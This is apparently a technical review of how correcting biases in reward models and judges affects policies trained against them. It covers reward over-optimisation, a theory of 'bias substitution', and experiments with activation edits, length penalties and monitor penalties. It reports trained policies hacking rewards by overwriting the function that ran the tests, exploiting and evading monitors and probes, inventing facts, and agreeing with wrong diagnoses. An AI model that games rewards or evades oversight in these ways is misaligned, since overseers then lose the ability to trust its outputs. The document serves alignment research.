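When a policy trains against an edited judge, its outputs move away from the labelled examples, and the edit helps determine how. Lamparth and colleagues' theory of reward bias substitution centres on this problem. They prove that a correction that improves a policy and one that damages it can get identical results on every test that uses fixed examples.

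### Over-optimising a fixed reward

The theory follows earlier research on rewards that nobody edits. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised policies against those. The true score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain under best-of-N followed

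gain = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at d = a/b, which is four times the KL. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. A KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given KL and merely acted like stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

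Simple noise cannot explain the fall in quality. If a judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected quality always rises with the score, though by less than the score suggests. For quality to fall, there must be another source of error. For example, the score may depend on a feature that tracks quality in ordinary responses but not in extreme ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, related the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. In their model, M comparisons and a KL budget of K allow a gain of at most

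σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K much beyond log(pM) brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data therefore raises the useful budget by only log 2, or about 0.7. The model assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside them, which is too pessimistic for a real reward model. Even so, the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth.

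*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gave an early sign that correcting the reward may not help. In its experiments on DPO and similar methods, adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Zero by construction

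Lamparth and colleagues study the correction itself. Let φ be a list of measurable features of a response, such as its length and how confident it sounds, and let r be the judge's score. The judge's linear reliance on the features is the set of weights g that best predicts r from them on the audit distribution, in the least-squares sense:

g = G⁻¹E[φr], with G = E[φφᵀ]

A single-axis correction reduces the reliance on one feature. The standard version subtracts that feature's part of the prediction:

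r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ

Putting r′ into the formula for g gives the new reliance. The term E[φφᵢ] is the i-th column of G, so multiplying it by G⁻¹ gives a vector eᵢ with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The new weights are

g′ = g − gᵢeᵢ

The edit sets the weight on the targeted feature to exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. It does this for every judge and every audit distribution, whether or not the feature was a real bias. If a developer measures reliance on length again with the same data and gets zero, this only confirms that the edit was calculated correctly.

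All averages in these formulas are over the audit distribution. The same regression can give different weights on an optimised policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimization gap. The gap can cause problems even when the weights stay the same.

### Two features and a normal distribution

Suppose a response has two features, length and expressed confidence, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Across the reference policy's responses, the features y follow a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix S. The judge's score is g·y. The optimal policy multiplies the reference density by exp(g·y/β), so its density is proportional to

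exp(−½(y − m)ᵀS⁻¹(y − m) + g·y/β)

Completing the square turns this into a normal density with the same covariance and with mean

m + Sg/β

In this example, m = 0, β = 1, and the judge rewards both features equally, so g = (1, 1). We set the correlation between the features to −0.5 because answers full of hedges tend to be longer. The table gives the optimised policy's averages for three weights on length.

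| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unedited) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 (full correction) | 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The full correction shortens the responses as intended, but it also doubles the rise in confidence, even though the judge's weight on confidence never changed. With the unedited judge, the reward for confidence raised confidence by 1 and the reward for length lowered it by 0.5, for a net rise of 0.5. Without the length reward, confidence rises by the full 1. Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real training run, where a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate.

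The corrected judge does not rely on length, yet its policy writes shorter responses than the reference policy. To keep length at the reference average, the judge would have to keep half its original weight on length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a related effect in language-model training. When a critic's continuous score was the reward, the strength of the debiasing determined which way the policy drifted.

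Under best-of-N, correcting the judge for one feature can shift another even if the two are uncorrelated. Best-of-N always keeps one response in N, so the amount of selection stays fixed when the judge's weights change. If length and confidence are independent and the judge weights them equally, selection acts equally on both. After the length correction, it acts only on confidence, and the selected responses' average confidence rises by a factor of √2, or 41%. With β held fixed, as in Lamparth and colleagues' theory, independent features would not affect each other in this way.

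### Classifying the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimised against the original judge with the one optimised against the corrected judge, using the same β and reference policy. They check whether the average true reward rose or fell, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. They formally define a feature as spurious if the average true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known.

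Adding a third feature, correctness, is enough to produce all the combinations. Suppose the true reward equals correctness and the judge's score is the sum of length, confidence and correctness. Confidence and correctness are uncorrelated, and β is still 1. Removing the length weight then changes average confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence, and the true reward by minus the correlation between length and correctness.

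| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Neutral substitution | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

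Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for a clean success, because the answers do improve. But it also leaves a stronger bias, which the developer may have to correct next.

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would raise the true reward. Or the feature may carry real information about quality, so that removing any of the feature does harm. In the table, a half-strength correction would halve the loss but not produce a gain, so the developer would do better to leave this judge unedited.

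"No effect" means no effect on true reward or on other spurious features. The policy's responses still become shorter, which a developer might have wanted for other reasons.

The outcome can also depend on the audit set used to fit the correction. In the examples so far, the score is an exact weighted sum of the features, so any audit set with enough variety gives the same weights. Suppose instead that length contributes y + y² to the score, where y is the number of standard deviations from average length. The score rises with length at average length, but at 1.5 standard deviations below average the slope is 1 + 2(−1.5) = −2, so audit sets with different typical lengths can give length different weights.

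For a judge of this kind, Lamparth and colleagues calculated a reliance on length of 1.0 from an audit set of average-length responses, and −1.4 from a set centred 1.5 standard deviations lower. The correction fitted to the short responses therefore added a reward for length instead of removing one. This correction raised the true reward by 0.14, whereas the one fitted to average-length responses lowered it by 0.10. The judge, the reference policy and β were the same in both cases.

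### The impossibility theorem

The table of outcomes also illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the audit set consists of responses in which the three features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The original judge, the corrected judge and the true reward do not change between rows, so neither do their scores on the audit responses. Only the reference policy changes, and the audit does not involve it. Any number a developer computes from the audit is therefore the same in all six rows, although the outcomes range from success to harm.

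Lamparth and colleagues prove that, for any β, there are four reference policies for which the same correction to the same judge produces success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, respectively. Every measurement on the audit distribution is identical in all four cases, including ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, correlation with true quality and linear reliance. The result therefore applies to benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Even knowing the true reward of every audit response, using a larger audit set or checking more features does not show which outcome will occur.

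The dependence on the policy also appears in experiments. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was right on every training example, but a policy could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. On questions with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, compared with about 67% after training on shuffled questions. Other models were less affected, and size alone did not predict how strongly a model was affected.

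Ranking tests also ignore the size of the rewards, which a correction can increase. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the judge gives length a weight of 0.5 and two other features a weight of 1 each, and length has correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 with those features. The length term partly cancels the other two, so removing it raises the mean squared reward from 1.25 to 2. This increase in reward size has the same effect as lowering β by about a fifth.

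### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is an existence result, so it shows that audit scores cannot guarantee a good outcome, but not how often they mislead in practice. The scores do carry some information. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025, cited by Lamparth and colleagues) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A developer could reasonably use such a score to discard bad reward models, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular correction worked.

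The proof also requires the audit distribution to differ from the reference policy. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the averages of both optimised policies without training either. The developer reweights the responses by exp(r/β) for one policy and exp(r′/β) for the other, normalising the weights for each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues point out that these estimates become unreliable when the optimised policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

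The two-feature example shows how quickly that happens. After reweighting, n responses are worth about

n·exp(−gᵀSg/β²)

ordinary ones. With the weights used above, gᵀSg is 1 both before and after the full correction. At β = 1, a thousand responses are worth about 370. At β = 0.25, it takes almost nine million responses to be worth one.

### What would be enough

Alongside the impossibility result, Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can correctly identify the outcome from the average true reward and the average of each spurious feature under both optimised policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these averages. The theorem's practical value is in its requirements: the developer needs outputs from a policy optimised against each version of the judge, a trusted measure of their quality, and a list of spurious features to track.

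The trusted measure is the hardest to supply, since a developer who could easily apply it to every output would not need the judge. But the developer can estimate two averages from trusted verdicts on only a sample of outputs, far fewer than training requires.

With finite samples, no average stays exactly the same, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds a tolerance, by default the margin of sampling error. A small study, with its wide margins, will therefore tend to find no redirection, while a very large one will find that almost every feature moved a little. Tracking more features also raises the risk of a false alarm. With five independent features and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Basing the tolerance on how large a change would matter avoids the dependence on sample size, but someone has to decide how large that is.

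### What counts as substitution

The formal definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another spurious feature, including a fall. In Lamparth and colleagues' proof, the two spurious features have a correlation of +0.5. At β = 1, removing the weight on one lowers the average of the other from 1.5 to 1.0, so the policy exploits the other feature less. The table of outcomes here reverses the sign of the correlation, so the policy exploits the other feature more, as the name suggests, and the theorem still holds.

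The change also doesn't depend on the judge's weight on confidence. If the judge in the two-feature example gave confidence no weight, removing the length reward would still raise average confidence by 0.5, but only from −0.5 to 0, the reference policy's level. Comparing both policies with the reference policy can show whether a bias has grown or a side effect has ended.

In this model, the loss of true reward comes entirely from the correlation between length and correctness. The loss would be the same if the judge ignored confidence, so the rise in confidence does not cause it. In a real policy, overconfidence might well displace careful answers, but the classification records only that the two changes occurred together.

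Averages can also hide changes. If a policy became much more confident on half its prompts and less confident by the same amount on the other half, its average confidence would not change. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that the biases developers usually correct, such as length and sycophancy, mostly shift the average. That argument is less reassuring for rare failures, where a small share of very bad outputs may matter more than the average.

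The classification covers only the features on the developer's list, so a clean result rules out substitution only among those features, as Lamparth and colleagues say. The classification also ignores shifts to features that carry some real information about quality. Length is often one of these, so a policy could exploit it far beyond the point where it helps without the method counting this as substitution.

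### From score corrections to activation edits

Lamparth and colleagues define the standard correction on scores, but the impossibility theorem also holds for activation edits. If a reward model's last activation consists of the three features in the table of outcomes and a linear head adds them up, projecting out the length axis gives exactly the corrected judge used in the proof.

The Gaussian formula carries over to the last layer of a larger reward model as well. There the score is w·h, so the coordinates of the activation can serve as the features. If the activations of the reference policy's responses followed a normal distribution with covariance Σ, projecting out v with strength α would change the optimised policy's average activation by

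−α(w·v)Σv/β

The average component along another direction u would change by −α(w·v)(uᵀΣv)/β. It stays the same only if u·h and v·h are uncorrelated across the reference policy's responses, which making u and v perpendicular, as Gram-Schmidt does, doesn't guarantee. Because real activations are not normally distributed and a policy chooses words rather than activations, the formula can help identify which features might move but can't reliably predict how far.

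A projection also targets v·h, which may track length imperfectly. Fein and colleagues' edit therefore does not guarantee zero reliance on length itself, even on the audit set. Repeating the measurement on the audit set is thus more informative than it is for the standard correction, but the result still describes only the audit responses.

Edits in earlier layers, such as CIRM and SteerRM, affect different responses differently, so there is no comparable formula for predicting the drift. The classification of outcomes still applies to these edits, and to policies trained with DPO on a judge's labels, because it uses only what the two policies produce. CIRM's causal reasoning does not make it an exception, because CIRM selects its neurons by correlation. Lamparth and colleagues note that preference data alone cannot identify a feature's direct effect on true reward.

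Monitors need separate treatment, because a thresholded alarm rewards a policy only for staying below the threshold. If a policy trains solely to avoid alarms, the optimal policy is at most the reference policy with the flagged outputs removed, however heavy the penalty. If the monitor passes 95% of the reference policy's outputs, no output becomes more than about 5% likelier, which leaves little room for drift. The training runs in *Unlocking the Critic* are consistent with this. Converting the critic's score to pass or fail kept response length within 13% of its starting value for 310 steps, but accuracy was lower than the continuous score had reached.

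Usually, though, the policy also trains on a reward for its task. The optimal policy then favours the outputs with the highest task reward among those the monitor passes. An edit that makes the monitor miss one rare kind of bad output can do great damage if that kind earns a high task reward.

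## What policies did when optimised against corrected judges

Few experiments have optimised a policy against a judge with edited activations. More have corrected the judge's score or changed only the training run, and these are weaker evidence about activation edits.

### DPO on labels from an edited judge

In the most direct test, Shinoda and colleagues edited two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, with CIRM, which holds the activations of style-related neurons at their medians. They then used the edited models to label preference pairs and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on those pairs with DPO.

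The table compares policies trained on labels from the unedited and the edited reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares each policy's answers with its own, which gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one meant to remove the effect of longer answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
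|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.5 → 41.9 | 47.5 → 50.1 | 7.45 → 7.53 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8 → 39.5 | 49.7 → 51.2 | 7.64 → 7.62 |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.8 → 59.2 | 57.2 → 56.6 | 8.01 → 7.89 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3 → 57.8 | 58.6 → 60.5 | 8.07 → 8.15 |

With CIRM, the length-controlled win rate rose in all four settings, by 2.2 points on average, and the raw win rate rose in three. MT-Bench scores rose in two settings and fell in two. A plain length penalty on the judge's score raised the length-controlled rate much more, by 5.4 points on average, but lowered the raw rate by 5.3. Regression on length also raised one average and lowered the other. CIRM was the only one of the three corrections to raise both averages.

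These gains may be partly noise, since the paper gives no margins of error. Shinoda and colleagues repeated the Llama and FsfairX experiment five times, leaving a different feature out of the edit each time. Leaving out exclamation marks left only about 100 more of the reward model's 2.2 million neurons unedited, yet the length-controlled win rate fell from 39.5% to 37.1%, below the result for the unedited judge. Leaving out length raised the MT-Bench score to 7.81, higher than any Llama policy in the main comparison. Either a few neurons have surprisingly large effects, or results vary between runs by about as much as CIRM changed them.

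With GRM, CIRM reduced the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one from 54.9% to 51.7%. With FsfairX, that share rose slightly, from 63.2% to 63.4%, and so did the shares for paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type. The policies trained on FsfairX's labels still improved, so a weaker preference for style cannot explain their gains.

Shinoda and colleagues also measured the five style features in Gemma's answers after training. With GRM as the judge, CIRM reduced the average length only from 1,538 to 1,511. The length penalty reduced it to 1,194, which is shorter than before DPO, but exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. This rise could be a small case of bias substitution, but it did not recur with FsfairX. The researchers did not track habits outside the five features, such as overconfidence or sycophancy. Scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice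 test that needs no grader, rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three settings and fell by 0.3 in the fourth.

The optimisation was also mild. The judge chose the best and worst of five responses that the original policy had already written, and never scored anything the policy wrote during training. A flaw that affects only unusual responses would rarely have come up.

The experiment shows that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 96.6% on RewardBench, against 89.1% for GRM with CIRM, but its labels produced slightly lower length-controlled win rates (40.6% for Llama and 59.0% for Gemma).

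### Best-of-64 with two corrections

Lamparth and colleagues compared an activation edit with a score correction under stronger selection. The edit was Fein and colleagues' last-layer projection of the length direction. The score correction was Huang, Qiu and colleagues' (2024) regression method, which Shinoda and colleagues used as a baseline. Lamparth and colleagues applied both to five reward models and used each model to choose among 64 responses per prompt from a small Llama model.

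The regression treats a score as the sum of a quality term q and a bias that depends only on the length ℓ:

r = q + b(ℓ)

To estimate b at a given length, the method fits a line to the scores of the closest third of the sample by length, giving more weight to nearer lengths. It repeats the fit with less weight on outliers, then subtracts the estimate from the score. It assumes that, on average, true quality does not vary with length.

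On AlpacaEval, the regression reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length, measured across all prompts together, from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the table gives the correlation within prompts. It also gives the length-controlled win rate against the responses that the unedited model chose, where 50% means no change.

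| Reward model | Correlation, unedited | Correlation, projection | Correlation, regression | Win rate, projection | Win rate, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7 | 48.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

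Projection moved every within-prompt correlation towards zero and improved selection for four of the five models. Regression left all four modern models with a negative correlation, which was larger than the original in three of them. Regression significantly improved selection for two models and worsened it for two. On GSM8K, it left all five models with a positive correlation, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

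A standard identity shows how this can happen. The overall covariance between score and length splits into a part within prompts and a part between them:

Cov(r, ℓ) = E[Cov(r, ℓ | x)] + Cov(E[r | x], E[ℓ | x])

Only the first part affects best-of-N. Regression pushes the sum towards zero, so the two parts can end up large and opposite.

Suppose an easy problem has solutions of 100 and 120 words that both score 3, and a hard problem has solutions of 200 and 220 words that both score 1. The judge has no length bias on either problem, but a straight line fitted to all four points falls by about 0.019 per word. The correction adds that much back per word, so the longer solution to each problem then scores almost 0.4 higher than the shorter one. Hard mathematics problems plausibly get longer solutions and lower scores, which would explain the positive correlations on GSM8K, though Lamparth and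 colleagues did not test this.

The projection avoids the problem because its direction comes from long and short responses to the same prompt. Its advantage may therefore come more from how it was fitted than from editing activations instead of scores. A regression fitted within prompts would be a fairer comparison.

Even the within-prompt correlation did not predict the outcome. AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse with a correlation near zero, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B improved with the most negative one. Some of these differences are small enough that they could come from the measure itself. In a study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other spurious features in the chosen responses, so the losses could come from overcorrection or substitution.

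### A length penalty during reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues' other experiment trained a policy but corrected only the judge's score. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the judge was Skywork-Llama-8B, and the reward was

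r − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They trained four runs with different random seeds at each of three penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8. They then had each policy give free-form answers to TriviaQA questions and state the probability that each answer was right. They also tested each policy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
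| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The stronger penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on free-form questions. Training without the penalty caused none of this damage. MMLU scores did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. A standard test of sycophancy, which measures how often the policy drops an answer when the user objects, showed no clear trend.

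Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, in which optimisation moved from length to confidence. This explanation is plausible because reward models tend to favour confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging. But falling accuracy accounts for 0.15 of the 0.19 increase in the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and rising confidence for 0.04. The researchers did not test whether the judge's preference for confidence drove the change.

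The penalty was also stronger than the length bias seems to have required. Training without it added only 12 tokens to responses, although a 256-token limit may have restricted the growth. At λ = 4, responses stayed close to their original length and the drop in accuracy was within the margin of error. The harm was clear at λ = 8, where responses were 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment used one policy, one judge and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a correction can backfire but not how common this is.

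Earlier work found a different side effect of the same kind of penalty. Miao and colleagues (2025, cited by Lamparth and colleagues) trained three policies with a length penalty and a different reward model. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. They showed the refusals with examples but did not measure them against a policy trained without the penalty.

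### What 30 published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the best-of-64 experiment. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 either did not measure how the correction affected policy quality or did not separate its effect from that of other changes.

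One of the five added a length penalty to the DPO loss. In one summarisation setting, the policy's win rate fell from about 56% to 45%, though each setting had a single training run. Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model alongside a small second model that absorbed the length bias, then discarded the second model. Human raters preferred the resulting policy 57% of the time, and its answers were shorter.

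None of the 30 works in the survey measured confidence in the policy's outputs, which is where the GRPO run found a problem. The survey's missing measurements are not evidence of failure.

Besides Fein and colleagues' projection, the survey covers a method by Song and colleagues that adjusts scores using sparse-autoencoder features and improved results in every tested combination of policy, dataset and reward model. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a method of this type for step-by-step reasoning. The method trains autoencoders on the reward model, finds features that distinguish reward hacking from normal reasoning steps, and corrects the score for them.

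### Penalising a policy when a monitor fires

A developer can also leave the judge unedited and add a monitor to the training run. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using programming problems with a known loophole that let the policy overwrite the function that ran the tests. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, with ten seeds per setup. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions or if accuracy collapsed.

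Without a monitor, policies hacked the reward in all ten runs. Wong and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor fired, using either a probe on the policy's activations or a language-model judge. Policies still hacked the reward in most runs. They learned to exploit flaws in both kinds of monitor, and the monitors became less accurate during training.

For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. These monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as the real ones, even at 70% accuracy. Their errors follow no pattern, so a policy has nothing to learn from them. In this task, a response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, and a penalty cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected rewards are

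hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3s

where s is the share of problems the policy can solve. At s = 0.35, the rate Wong and colleagues use for the point where hacking emerges, an honest attempt earns 1.25. But if a real monitor always misses some particular kind of hack, that kind earns the full 3.5, however accurate the monitor is on labelled examples.

The formula may also explain why easier problems helped. On the standard set, the policy started with s = 0.20, where hacking and honest work earn the same. On an easier set, it started at 0.49, where honest work earns 1.67. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easier set hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average than on the standard set.

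Judges' accuracy before policy training was a poor predictor of which judge would work. Four language-model judges performed similarly on the labelled set, but the more capable ones stayed more accurate during training. With GLM 5.1 as the monitor, the trained policy solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Checking with another judge gave limited protection. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43 points, and three judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same outputs.

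Stronger penalties reduced hacking, but when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Screening, which drops flagged responses from training, stopped the policy's activations from shifting away from what the probe detected, but some runs still hacked by exploiting errors the probe had from the start.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They also used screening with probes and a more capable language-model judge. In a medical chat task, where the hack was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the redesigned probe and judge each cut hacking by more than 22 points compared with no monitor. In a biography-writing task, where the hack was inventing facts, the redesigned judge cut hacking by 86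 points and the probe by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the bad examples in its training set but caught about 30% of the hacks that emerged as the policy trained.

Penalties work more reliably when hacks are detected reliably. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a second coding testbed, used some knowledge of the true reward or of whether a response was a hack. All four interventions it tested brought hacking below 20%, but only penalties and filtering the initial training data preserved performance on the task. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on other programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another.

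### Internal features as rewards

Some researchers build the internal signal into the training objective. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measures how far each response's hidden state lies along a direction associated with taking shortcuts. It then reduces the response's advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the group average in GRPO, by

p = α max(z, 0)

where z is the reading relative to the average. Below-average readings earn no bonus, because a bonus would reward the policy for lowering the reading itself. The judge's score stays the same, and only the training update changes.

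The most detailed positive result is from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims. One set of probes flags doubtful claims in the model's text. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and a second set of probes estimates whether it resolved the problem. The reward is that estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

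With best-of-32 selection, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained policy writing fewer false claims. Another 35 came from the policy writing more carefully after corrections were inserted into its text during generation, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

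Prasad and colleagues also looked for side effects. The policy made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini rated its answers better than the original model's 50.9% of the time, and most benchmark scores barely moved, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. When the probes were used to choose among corrections from the original model, the success rate kept rising up to 256 samples, with no sign of over-optimisation. At 256 samples, selecting with the probes beat selecting with Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 points.

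The main weakness is that Gemini labelled the examples used to fit the probes and also graded the final results. A policy that learned to exploit a mistake shared by the probes and Gemini would appear to have improved. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

During training, their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could change its reward only by changing its text. Wong and colleagues' probes read the policy's own activations, so training could also change the reward by altering those activations without changing the text. A frozen copy rules this out, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that it caused the better result.

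A probe that reads the policy's own activations does not always weaken during training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that training with DPO could strengthen the probe's signal, while supervised fine-tuning with a probe penalty led the policy to partly evade the probe and did no better than ordinary methods. Toxicity is easy to detect in the text itself, which may make it an easier case than deception or reward hacking. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to systems that answer from retrieved documents. Prasad and colleagues found that correcting claims was easier for their policy to learn than evading the probes, but warn that further optimisation could reverse this.

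## How to test an edited judge before relying on it

A test of an edited judge has to include a policy, because scores on fixed examples cannot guarantee that the edit will improve one. Starting with fixed examples still makes sense, since they take little compute and can expose a bad edit before anyone trains a policy against the edited judge. The unedited judge should go through every step too, to show whether the edit improved on it.

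### Fitting and tuning the edit

The developer should first divide the labelled examples into separate sets for fitting the direction, choosing the strength and running the final test. Xu and colleagues used 45% of their data for fitting, 15% for tuning and 40% for testing, and they kept three of their nine benchmarks for testing only. Reserving whole benchmarks matters because examples from one source share accidental features, and a direction that relies on such a feature could pass an ordinary held-out test.

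The final test should count both the verdicts the edit corrected and the correct verdicts it made wrong. It should count them separately for pairs where the better response has more of the targeted feature and pairs where it has less, since overcorrection shows up only in the first group.

A random direction of equal size shows whether the fitted direction matters or any disturbance would do. For a projection, simply replacing v with a random unit vector u is too weak a control, because the activation has almost no component along u to remove. A fairer control changes each activation by the same amount as the real edit:

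h′ = h − α(v·h)u

Random directions had little effect on Xu and colleagues' judges, so comparing an edit with a random direction is a weak test. A stricter test compares it with a direction refitted after randomly swapping the two texts in each pair, which comes from the same texts but no longer represents the feature.

Testers should also compare the edit with a simple score adjustment, such as a length penalty tuned on the same labels. CIRM's neuron edit did worse than a length penalty on RM-Bench. If the two do equally well, the penalty is the better choice because its effect is easier to understand. For a monitor, the simple adjustment is a new threshold, and the two should be compared at the same false positive rate.

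### Optimising a policy against both judges

Best-of-N sampling is the least compute-intensive way to test a judge under optimization pressure. The developer draws, for example, 64 responses to each prompt and selects the one each judge scores highest. The original and edited judges can score the same responses, so testing the second judge doesn't require generating more.

If the judge will train a policy, the developer should also do a short training run with each version. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. When the researchers used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the scores predicted the policy's performance much less well. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the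 policy because they came from a different starting model than the policy.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two reference policies of different lineages. One should be the policy the developer intends to use. Testing with the other shows whether the result depends on that choice, which gives some warning of what could happen when the policy changes.

They also recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs, regardless of which one the edit targets, because these features tend to change together. In 14,375 responses to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A correction that favours short answers could therefore favour sycophantic ones too.

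A list written in advance will miss some biases. An automated audit cited by Lamparth and colleagues examined Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in their length-penalty experiment. The audit rewrote answers without changing their length and found that 10 of 17 candidate attributes were favoured by the reward model but disfavoured by a stronger judge. These included invented quotations and triple spaces between words. Such a search can add features to the list, but the developer still has to measure them in the policy's outputs.

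An edit can also change the size of the rewards, which acts like a change in β. Lamparth and colleagues suggest reporting the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of responses before and after the edit. The standard deviation is best computed within each prompt, because only score differences within a prompt affect training. A second run with the edited scores rescaled to their pre-edit standard deviation would show how much of the change in the policy comes from scale alone.

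If the policy gets worse, the developer can repeat the test with weaker versions of the edit, and should drop the edit if none of them helps.

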